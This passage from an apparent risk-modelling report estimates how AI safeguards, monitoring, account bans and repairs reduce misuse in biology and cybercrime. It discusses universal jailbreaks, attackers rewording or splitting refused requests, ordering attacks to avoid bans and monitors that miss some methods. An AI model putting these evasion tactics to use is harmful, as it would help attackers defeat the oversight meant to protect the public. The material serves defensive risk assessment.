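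The gap between the curves looks much wider for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give, and the curve could rise as people learn to use them better. Experts should therefore draw separate curves for projects limited by knowledge and projects limited by practical skill.

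### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit some are false but argue that all can be made conservative by choosing values that, if wrong, overstate the risk. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs but think it is still generally more helpful than no model. AISI expects developers to adapt the model to their own circumstances.

| Assumption | What could make the estimated risk too low | What could make it too high |
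|---|---|---|
| 1. No attempt shorter than two weeks succeeds | Quick successes | |
| 2. The number of attempts a year is fixed | The AI system attracts attackers | Safeguards put people off |
| 3. Attempts are independent | Attackers share a jailbreak | |
| 4. The AI system affects risk only through time | More damage per success | Worse answers after a jailbreak, or more time for the police |
| 5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order | They avoid the requests that are hardest to get answered | Wrong answers force them to ask again |
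| 6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and cannot use more | They benefit from extra requests, or Q is too high | Q is too low |

### The number and length of attempts

The worked example breaks the first assumption, because its unsafeguarded curve gives a 0.2% chance of success after 10 days. If 100 people a year made 10-day attempts, the safeguards would leave each with 3.3 useful days and about a 0.07% chance of success. Together they would add 0.067 successes a year, raising the residual risk by more than a third. The two-week limit is therefore safe only if experts are confident that the curve is practically zero before two weeks. They should check this again for each new model, since better help can shorten the whole project.

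Holding the number of attempts constant can overstate or understate the uplift. If the safeguarded chatbot encourages ten more people a year to try, there are 30 attempts and 0.276 expected successes. The uplift is then 0.2, nearly double the original 0.108. The analyst can allow for this by using separate values of a for the worlds with and without the AI system.

Safeguards can also reduce the number of attempts without delaying a determined attacker much. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models open-weight releases whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. In its model, these safeguards still deter a share of opportunistic misuse, and this benefit can outweigh the friction they create for defenders. The result is theoretical and does not establish how large that share is. In the uplift model, a safeguard that takes no time to remove has no value. But if such a safeguard deterred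 a quarter of the attackers in the example from using AI, and they then worked without it, expected successes would drop from 0.72 to about 0.56.

The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual chances, even if the attempts are not independent. But measuring E(r) while no universal jailbreak is public and then applying it to every year underestimates the long-run average. If one year in ten has a public jailbreak that works all year, that average is 0.9 × 0.184 + 0.1 × 0.72, or about 0.24 successes a year.

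The equations use the same willingness-to-pay distribution with and without safeguards, which is another assumption missing from the list. Someone prepared to spend 270 days may quit after 90 if the chatbot keeps refusing. If all the 270-day attackers did so, the residual risk would be 0.104 instead of 0.184. But an AI system can also encourage people to persist. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI started more of the tasks and got further through them, though they were no more likely to finish the core sequence.

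### Is time the only way AI helps?

Assumption 4 allows AI to help attackers in ways other than saving time, because a time-cost curve can include anything that raises the chance of success within a given number of days. For example, the more accurate answers that Zhang and colleagues measured would raise p_pre. But the model assumes that AI has no effect on the number of attempts or the damage from each success.

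*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the increase in risk, and none dominated across the nine. The estimates come from experts and from AI models acting as experts, and the paper advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Even so, a model that holds two or three of these factors fixed will probably underestimate uplift in cybercrime. In the worked example, if AI raised the damage per success by a quarter, the uplift would be 43% higher.

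Rodriguez and others also concentrate on effort. According to Murray and colleagues, they identify the steps that need at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then measure how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate each step's likelihood, which they think may apply to more kinds of harm. Time is the more convenient unit for a developer who has red-team hours to interpret.

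Assumption 4 also implies that safeguards only slow attackers down, so an attacker who gets past them receives help as good as the unsafeguarded system's. This was doubtful for older models, but it is now a reasonable approximation. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models, using science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33% of its accuracy, while the most capable, Opus 4.6, lost about 8%. Under the strongest attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, however, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so the risk model may overestimate the risk for long automated projects.

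Delay also increases the chance that somebody notices the project. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* gives this as one of two reasons why time matters in security; the other is that attackers tend to avoid costly targets. The shifted curve omits the risk of detection. It gives the 90-day attacker the same 1% chance of success that he would have had after 30 days, although he has been exposed for 60 days longer. If the police had a 0.5% chance of finding him on each of those extra days, his chance of success would fall to about 0.74%. The uplift model therefore overestimates the residual risk from plots that leave visible traces.

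### Do attackers make the same requests?

The fifth assumption is the weakest. An attacker who is refused has a strong reason to change what he asks for, and some requests are much easier to replace than others.

Return to the 90 requests that took 60 days of evasion. Suppose that 75 of them take 0.2 days each and the remaining 15 take three days each. Those 15 requests account for 45 of the 60 days. If the attacker can find each of these answers elsewhere with a day's reading, he loses 30 days instead of 60. He now loses one day for each useful day, and the same saving throughout the project would give:

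| Days invested | Useful days with the same requests | Chance | Useful days after replacing the hardest | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.2% | 15 | 0.4% |
| 90 | 30 | 1% | 45 | 2% |
| 270 | 90 | 5% | 135 | 7.5% |

Expected successes rise from 0.184 to 0.318 a year, and the uplift more than doubles, from 0.108 to 0.242. The only change is the attacker's choice of requests; the safeguards and the red team's results are the same as before.

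Clymer and colleagues partly address this: their testers may reword or split up requests and take the easiest first, which raises the risk estimate. But testers get credit only for information in the AI system's own answers. Answers they find in a library or get from another AI model do not count, although these would help a real attacker just as much.

An attacker may even get the replacement from the same chatbot. Nearly 90% of the participants Zhang and colleagues asked reported little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. They were answering technical test questions and could use several AI models, so this does not show that openly harmful requests would succeed. But it suggests that an attacker who can break a project into ordinary-looking questions may lose very little time. The earlier experiments with pairs of models support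 this, because the strong model never had to give a prohibited answer.

Conversely, the model overestimates the progress of an attacker who loses time to wrong answers. This error is probably smaller for skilled attackers, who are also better at finding replacements.

A developer can test this assumption by giving some testers a harmless project of similar difficulty and letting them use any source they like. If they finish much sooner than the evasion cost curve predicts, the curve overstates how long attackers need and therefore how safe the system is. Until the developer has run this test, the analyst should remove the most time-consuming requests from the calculation, add a plausible estimate of the time and effort needed to replace them, and report the results with and without this change.

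### Requests per day

Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of useful requests per day at an upper bound to keep the estimate cautious. This works for the rule under which the developer repairs known weaknesses after a certain number of successes, because testers get more use out of each weakness before it is repaired. In the equation that shifts the curve, a high value makes the estimate less cautious.

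The equation multiplies the number of requests in a useful day by the time needed to get each one answered. If the attacker makes three requests in a useful day and each takes two thirds of a day to get answered, he loses two days for each useful day. If he needs only one prohibited answer a day, he loses two thirds of a day, and expected successes rise from 0.184 to about 0.40 a year. A cautious analyst should therefore use a high number for the repair rule and a low one for Q.

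The other half of the assumption is that extra requests do not help. The laboratory trial offers some support, since participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. But the estimate is imprecise, and growing cells takes days no matter how much a chatbot can answer in an hour.

Software has no such natural delay. The AI Security Institute reports that raising the limit on computing power changes how difficult a task AI agents can solve in tests. An attacker who gets past an agent's safeguards could run it all night and make far more progress than someone asking three questions a day. The analyst therefore needs a separate time-cost curve for hacking at each level of computing power an attacker could afford.

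## Calculate residual risk from chains of steps

The uplift model treats a project as a single block of time. The other main method divides the project into steps and estimates the attacker's chance of completing each one. The risk is still the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, but the analyst now finds the chance of success by combining the chances for each step. The analyst calculates the risk for each kind of crime and adds up the results.

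The method comes from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees, which trace a first failure forward to its possible outcomes (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail in advance, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is. Misuse is one of the easier cases to model because the steps of a fraud or a network intrusion are well known.

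### Required and alternative steps

If the attacker has to complete every step, the chance of success is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing that step for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. People who get through a hard first step tend to be more skilled than average, so an analyst who uses the average attacker's chance at every step will usually underestimate the total. 

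If any one of several independent routes is enough and the attacker can try them all, the chance is one minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an intruder can enter a company's network by either of two routes, with chances of success of 0.2 and 0.1. If he tries both, his chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. He then has to complete two more steps, with chances of 0.5 and 0.4, so his overall chance is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.056. If he has time for only one route and takes the better one, his overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04.

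Defenders can also use the chain to find where a defence would help most. Completely closing the weaker entry route lowers the overall chance from 0.056 to 0.04, while halving the attacker's chance of success at either later step lowers it to 0.028.

### Retries and budgets

The figure of 0.056 assumes that the intruder tries everything once. Suppose instead that he can retry each step once, including both entry routes, and that each retry is independent of the first try. His chances become:

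- **Entry:** 1 − (0.8 × 0.9)² = 0.48
- **Second step:** 1 − 0.5² = 0.75
- **Third step:** 1 − 0.6² = 0.64

The overall chance is now 0.23, four times as high. With 1,000 attempts a year and $50,000 of damage per success, the expected loss rises from $2.8 million to about $11.6 million, although neither the intruder's skill nor the company's defences have changed. An estimate of a step's chance of success is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries it covers.

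Retries also use up the budget. If every try takes ten hours and the intruder tries the better entry route twice before turning to the other, his chance depends on his hours as follows:

| Hours available | Chance of completing all the steps |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 0.23 |

An intruder who never retries needs at most 40 hours, and more time would not raise his chance of success above 0.056. One who can retry is twice as likely to succeed in the same 40 hours. For example, if he gets in on the first try, he can use the spare try on a later step.

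These figures are correct only if the retries are independent. If a retry always fails when the first try did, the chance stays at 0.056. An analyst who cannot tell how closely the failures are linked should therefore report both 0.056 and 0.23.

### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. At one end, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 diverts a company's invoice payments. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, are in the middle, with about ten people and $1 million. At the other end, a leading state spies on a weapons manufacturer.

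The researchers first estimated how often each crime would happen without AI, how likely it would be to succeed and how much damage it would do, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They kept the objectives at which failure would end the attempt and multiplied together the chances of success at each. Where an objective had several methods, the attacker might need all of them to work, might need just one to work and be able to try them all, or might need one to work but be able to try only one.

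To estimate how AI changes these figures, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range.

The questions tied each quantity to a benchmark by asking, in effect, what the attacker's chance of success at a step would be if he had an AI system that could solve a particular hacking exercise and all the easier ones. The exercises came from Cybench, a set of competition problems, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Once the experts have answered, an analyst can estimate the risk from a new AI system from its benchmark scores.

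However, AI systems do not solve exercises in order of difficulty. The best system with published BountyBench results had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This credits it with 12 tasks it had not solved and leaves out three harder ones it had solved.

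One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds. They also had the model estimate the ransomware scenario. Its figures for the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger than the model's, in some comparisons more than ten times as large, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

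The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert and draws every input from that expert's ranges, so estimates from different experts are never mixed in the same run. Suppose one expert gives each step of a two-step chain a probability of 0.8, and another gives each step 0.2. Multiplying each expert's estimates and then averaging the results gives (0.64 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.34. Averaging the estimates for each step before multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5, or only 0.25.

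With the AI systems of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for the amateur. AI tended to help most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, although this varied widely between scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest, and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to make them.

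Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead or slow down these attackers, but part of the fall has a statistical cause. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with a mean of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the range without AI is 5 to 100 and the most likely value is 10, the mean is about 24. If the simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value with AI but narrows the range to 8–12, the mean drops to 10. The expected harm falls by more than half, although the best guess has not changed. Whenever AI makes attackers less effective in a model, analysts should check whether a narrower range caused the result.

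The models also leave assumptions about retries to the experts. Each expert gives a single probability that covers every use of a method during the attempt, so one expert may assume one try and another several. In the earlier example, that difference alone changed the answer fourfold. Each type of attacker has a budget, but the calculation never deducts anything from it.

### The models assume full access

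All nine models assume that the attacker has complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Their results therefore estimate the risk from a system without safeguards, and a developer who reported them as residual risk would be leaving out any reduction in risk from its safeguards.

The researchers justified the assumption by noting that even leading models could still be jailbroken in 2025. It remains reasonable for open-weight models but is now too pessimistic for some closed ones. Timm and colleagues tested four leading models in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak for two of them.

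*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gains access. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds:

R = R_none + s × (R_full − R_none)

Here R_none is the risk without the AI system, R_full is the risk when every attacker has full access to it, and s is the factor for access. If a crime costs $100 million a year without AI and $150 million with full access, a factor of 0.2 gives a residual risk of $110 million. Multiplying $150 million by 0.2 would wrongly give $30 million, because the system's safeguards can't stop crimes committed without it.

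### Exposure multipliers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use such a factor to compare ways of releasing the same AI model. Their exposure multiplier is the added harm under one release condition divided by the added harm when the model is available through a public API, a programming interface open to ordinary customers. It can exceed 1, because people can copy and alter published weights. For each release condition and type of attacker, the multiplier is

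s = A × C × T × D + L

where A is the attackers' access, C the share of the model's capability they retain, T how much they can use it, D the chance of avoiding detection, and L an allowance for leaks such as stolen weights. If 30% of attackers gain access, keep 80% of the capability, work at half speed and go undetected 60% of the time, and leaks add 0.01, then s is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.01, or about 0.08.

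The paper's own values cover attackers from the low-skilled in tier 1 to leading states in tier 5. The last column gives the resulting added cybercrime for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Release condition | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
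| Public API | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

A developer can also use the formula to set a target. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to 1 / 67.9, or about 1.5%, of the public level. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses $1 billion as one of its thresholds for catastrophe. That threshold applies to a single incident, whereas the figure here is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

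Anterola and colleagues call the multipliers "uncited author priors", meaning their own guesses, and say nobody should base a release decision on them without independent checks. The dollar figures also scale with an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly cybercrime, which has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The only conclusion the paper treats as firm is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year.

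Some of the guesses are questionable. The multipliers for safety filters fall as attackers become more skilled, which implies that filters work better against a state than against an amateur, when the opposite seems more likely. The model also assumes that an attacker shut out of one AI system has no AI at all, even if he could switch to another.

The total of $67.9 billion includes only the extra attempts AI makes possible. If existing criminals in the first three tiers also reached the success rates the paper gives for those extra attempts, they would add $96.5 billion. The model also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If that prevented 75% of the added harm from the first two tiers, the total would drop from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

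### One chance estimated in two ways

Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attacker takes over a company's network. One comes from AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion, mentioned earlier, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs, for a chance of 0.60. The other multiplies seven step chances taken from the December 2025 ransomware model:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

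The paper does not explain this sevenfold gap. Part of it arises because the simulation gives the attacker initial access. Without the first factor, the product is 0.14. If the attacker could also retry each of the other six steps once, independently, the product would be 0.56, close to the measured result.

Retries are therefore a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The probabilities for each step describe ransomware gangs, while the simulation tests a single AI model on a fixed exercise. With only ten runs, the simulation's success rate is also uncertain, with a range of about 0.26 to 0.88.

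Each run of the simulation had a budget of 100 million tokens. In earlier tests of the same kind, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that reports a chance of success from such a test should state the budget, since a criminal may be able to afford a larger one.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | Time and effort | Chain of steps |
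|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Red-team hours and time-cost curves | Crime records and the chance of each step |
| Effect of safeguards | They use up the attacker's time | They reduce the added harm by a multiplier |
| Attacker's budget | Always explicit | Hidden unless the analyst adds it |
| AI's effect on the number of attempts and the damage | Usually held fixed | Estimated separately |
| Shows which step to defend | No | Yes |

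The time-and-effort method is better for deciding whether a system's safeguards are strong enough, particularly against long projects that need many answers from the system. A red team can measure its inputs, and it shows how the result changes with the attacker's persistence. The chain-of-steps method is better for established crimes with many attempts a year, because the estimate can start from past losses.

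Anterola and colleagues could not set a numerical limit for biological weapons because there are almost no past cases and no well-validated test covers every stage. They also warn that modelling only one route through a stage that has several makes the estimated chance too low. The time-and-effort method relies on expert judgement here too, but a trial such as the one by Hong and colleagues can at least measure points on its curves.

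An analyst can also combine the methods by deducting the time lost to safeguards from the budget for the steps. Suppose that the intruder in the earlier example needs an AI system's help throughout, and that its safeguards cost him 40 hours before he can start:

| Total budget | Chance without safeguards | Chance with safeguards | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
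| 80 hours | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 120 hours | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 |

The same safeguards stop the first intruder, halve the second one's chance and make no difference to the third. If attackers are divided equally among the three budgets, the multiplier for the whole group is about 0.52. A developer with red-team results should calculate the multiplier from hours and budgets instead of guessing. The chances given for each step must then describe an attacker with full access. If the experts have already allowed for refusals, applying the multiplier counts the safeguards twice and understates the residual risk.

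## Add the defender's bans and repairs

Most of the calculations so far treated the safeguards as fixed, but in practice the developer watches for misuse, bans accounts and repairs weaknesses while the attacker works. A ban limits how many attacks one person can make, while a repair takes a method away from everyone who uses it.

### How bans change the order of attacks

In the three-attack example, A takes 20 hours and has a 0.3 chance of success, B takes 60 hours and has a 0.5 chance, and C takes 5 hours and has a 0.1 chance. An attacker with 85 hours has a 0.685 chance of success whatever order they try the attacks in, but the order C, A, B takes the least time on average.

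Now suppose that each failure has a 0.4 chance of leading to a ban, and that the attacker cannot get another account. After a failure, he reaches the next attack only 60% of the time. His chance of success becomes:

- **C, A, B:** 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.6) × 0.3 + (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.375
- **B, A, C:** 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) × 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.1 = 0.603

An analyst who keeps the old order will therefore understate this attacker's chance of success by more than a third.

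The best order follows from swapping two neighbouring attacks, as before. Putting attack i ahead of attack j changes the chance of success in proportion to 0.4 × (pᵢ − pⱼ), so the attacker should start with the attack most likely to work, whatever it costs. If some attacks are more conspicuous than others, he should rank them by

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

where d is the chance that a failure leads to a ban. The denominator is the chance that the attack ends the sequence, through either success or a ban. If d is 0.8 for B, 0.4 for A and 0.05 for C, the scores are 0.56, 0.52 and 0.69, so the quiet attack C comes first again.

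The order B, A, C takes 67 hours on average, compared with 29 for C, A, B, so it suits an attacker who has few accounts but plenty of time. If success is worth only 100 hours to the attacker, his best plan is to try A, then C, and skip B, which gives him a 0.34 chance of success.

Spare accounts weaken the effect of bans quickly:

| Accounts available | Chance with C, A, B | Chance with B, A, C |
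|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.603 |
| 2 | 0.635 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Bans cannot stop the attacker if he has three accounts, because he makes only three attacks, but they can delay him. If each replacement account takes 10 hours to open, he needs up to 105 hours to complete all three attacks. The ban evaluation described earlier measures this delay. If he cannot replace accounts at any price, the model also needs a fixed limit on the number of accounts.

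### False alarms

A developer could ban more attackers by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also ban more ordinary users. Suppose the users of a biology service send a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. An automated monitor flags 5% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the rest. That makes about 1,000 false alarms and five correct flags a day. If every flag led to a ban, an ordinary user would have a 9.5% chance of losing the account within 100 requests.

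People therefore have to check the flags before the developer bans anyone. At five minutes each, the checks take about 84 hours of work a day. The number of flags reviewers can handle limits how sensitive the monitor can be, and a backlog gives attackers more time. Strict bans can also drive legitimate biologists to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

Monitoring whole accounts works better than judging each message alone. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. With the larger of two AI models as the judge, this chance rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for accounts. With the smaller one, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms also became much more common when misuse made up a small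 share of a user's requests. The method works only if the developer can trace requests to one person, so the results do not apply to attackers who spread their work over several accounts.

### Containing misuse when most attacks succeed

A system can fail a red-team test badly and still be hard to misuse for a long project. Suppose it answers every harmful request, but monitoring has an independent 5% chance of exposing the attacker each time. Reviewers then ban him and report him to the police. His chance of exposure depends on how many answers he needs:

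| Answers needed | Chance of exposure before he has them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The case for relying on monitoring depends on the last row. If a novice needs hundreds of answers to make a biological weapon, the developer has hundreds of chances to detect the attempt, so it does not need a model that resists every attack. The developer could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of its main model, offer that knowledge through a separate service with strict identity checks, and have experts review the most suspicious requests there. A red team would then test whether anyone can get, say, 50 dangerous answers without being detected.

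The chance that someone succeeds also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 people each need 100 answers, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them gets all 100 without exposure. The developer can suspend the service or strengthen the monitoring once it has exposed a few serious attempts. If attempts come one after another and the developer suspends the service after the fourth exposure, an average of about 0.02 attempts succeed before then, but if all 200 people work at the same time, the suspension may come too late.

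The figure of 99.4% also depends on each answer having an independent chance of being flagged. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that the monitor never notices. The chance of exposing a random attacker then drops to about 90% and cannot go higher, however many answers he needs. Using several different monitors helps only if the same method does not fool them all. If reviews are slow, an attacker who collects 100 answers in an afternoon will finish before a reviewer reads the first flag. Pausing accounts while they await review would reduce this problem, but it would also interrupt some innocent users.

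Monitoring offers little protection when one or two answers are enough to cause serious harm. More capable models may make such cases more common, because a single answer could replace weeks of expert advice. Developers also can't monitor or ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Cybercrime is different because thousands of skilled criminals already exist, and AI mainly makes their work cheaper. If 100,000 harmful requests led to $100 million of damage, the average would be $1,000 a request, and missing a few hundred would not be a catastrophe. The developer can therefore tolerate a less reliable monitor. However, general-purpose models have to be able to help with programming, so hacking knowledge is harder to confine to a separate service with identity checks.

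### A universal jailbreak after release

Bans act on one attacker at a time, but a universal jailbreak can help all of them at once. Clymer and colleagues use the simulation mentioned earlier to ask how quickly a developer would have to respond. When the jailbreak appears, attackers partway through a project keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. The hypothetical developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, a figure Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. Risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves two months to spare.

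The worked example for the uplift model shows where such a margin comes from. It had 20 attempts a year, lasting 30, 90 or 270 days, and the safeguards cost attackers two days for each useful day. Consider a 90-day project that ends 30 days after the jailbreak. Its first 60 days gave the attacker 20 useful days, and the last 30 were all useful. His total is 50 useful days instead of 30, and his chance of success is 2.3% instead of 1%. The same calculation for all the projects gives:

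| Days since the jailbreak | Expected successes, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 0.48 |
| 90 | 0.59 |
| 270 | 0.72 |

The developer has a little over two months to respond if the acceptable limit is 0.5 successes a year, but less than three weeks if it is 0.3. The time available therefore depends heavily on how far the initial risk was below the limit.

It also depends on when successes happen. The table, like the pseudo-code that Clymer and colleagues published, counts a success on the day a project ends. If attackers can instead succeed at any point along the way, the rate triples to 0.55 as soon as the jailbreak appears, because everyone starts progressing three times as fast. Both limits would then fail on the first day. (As printed, the pseudo-code also counts progress made before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the risk and make the margin look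 shorter.)

The risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, but the developer can't start its one-month response until it notices the jailbreak. If attackers share the method privately for the first 70 days, the response ends on day 100, about ten days after the risk crosses the threshold.

A repair does not undo the progress attackers have already made. If the developer in the worked example closes the jailbreak after 30 days, the rate is still 0.29 a month later, because people who used the jailbreak are further along. Even this may be optimistic, because an attacker who expects a repair can collect all the answers he needs on the first day, and closing the jailbreak afterwards will not slow him down.

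### How much one repair covers

A repair is worth more if it also blocks attacks that the developer has not seen. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether repairs do this, using six kinds of attack on three AI models protected by input filters. They gave each defence one successful example of each kind, had a language model write 1,000 similar attacks, and used these to improve the defence. The best method, which retrained the filter, cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. After retraining, the average success rate was about 1.3% with the generated attacks and 12% without them.

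Repairs and bans are much stronger together. Suppose a method works half the time, and a repair cuts the success rate of an altered version to a fifteenth of that, or about 3% per try. Twenty independent tries would still give the attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success. But if each failure carries a 40% chance of a ban, the attacker has only an 8% chance of succeeding before losing the account.

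These results are optimistic about how well real repairs would work. Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, but an attacker can study the repaired system and look for attacks it still misses. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, and they warn that repairs are a poor defence where one answer can cause substantial harm.

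Repairs also become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and found that it became less accurate over the next nine months as attacks changed. The change was slow enough that the detector could keep up if it was regularly retrained, even on its own labels instead of new human ones.

A red team may find too few jailbreaks to show how well a developer's repairs work. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak it finds and giving each version to a different tester. The developer can then test the repair process several times instead of once.

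### Can a developer find and repair every attack?

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives conditions under which the answer is yes. The model has N possible attacks and proceeds in rounds of testing and repair. In each round, the developer finds each attack that still works with probability at least e. It repairs everything it finds before the next round, and later updates never undo a repair.

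Under these conditions, an attack survives one round with a chance of at most 1 − e, and t rounds with a chance of at most (1 − e)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The chance that any attack remains after t rounds is therefore at most

N(1 − e)ᵗ

Because (1 − e)ᵗ is never larger than exp(−et), the developer can be sure of keeping this chance below δ if it runs at least

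ln(N / δ) / e

rounds. For 1,000 attacks, a 5% chance of finding each one per round and 99% confidence, this is ln(100,000) / 0.05, or 231 rounds after rounding up. (Using the original bound directly, 225 are enough.) At one round a day, the work takes less than eight months. At one a week, it takes nearly four and a half years.

Having ten times as many attacks would add only 46 rounds, but halving the chance of finding each one would double the total number of rounds. The hardest attacks to find therefore matter more than the number of attacks. If each repair works only half the time, e falls to 0.025 and the developer needs 461 rounds, assuming failed repairs do no damage.

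A developer needs far fewer rounds of testing when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. Suppose the developer tests one attack per round, chosen at random from the same 1,000. If each repair blocks only the attack tested, the developer needs about 7,500 rounds on average to block them all. If the attacks form 100 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the developer needs about 520 rounds on average.

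The conditions are demanding. If the red team never searches the area that contains certain attacks, e is zero for those attacks and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also counts an attack as discovered when the developer learns of it only because somebody has used it to cause harm.

Keeping old repairs working is also difficult, because retraining a model can weaken its earlier protections. If each closed attack has a 0.1% chance per round of working again, about 20 of the 1,000 attacks will be open at any time in the long run. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of past attacks and harmless requests, and checking that every update blocks the attacks and allows the harmless requests. Including harmless requests prevents a developer from passing the test by blocking everything.

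### Why the guarantee fails when attacks keep appearing

The theorem requires a fixed list of attacks, but new features, longer conversations and new tools all add to the list. Majumdar and Chavan show that the developer can still repair each attack eventually, as long as its chance of finding that attack does not fall too quickly. But there may never be a time when it has repaired them all.

Suppose one new attack becomes possible each round, and the developer has a 5% chance per round of finding and repairing each attack that still works. An attack then works for 20 rounds on average, so an attacker who arrives in any given round has about 20 working attacks available, even though the developer eventually repairs every one.

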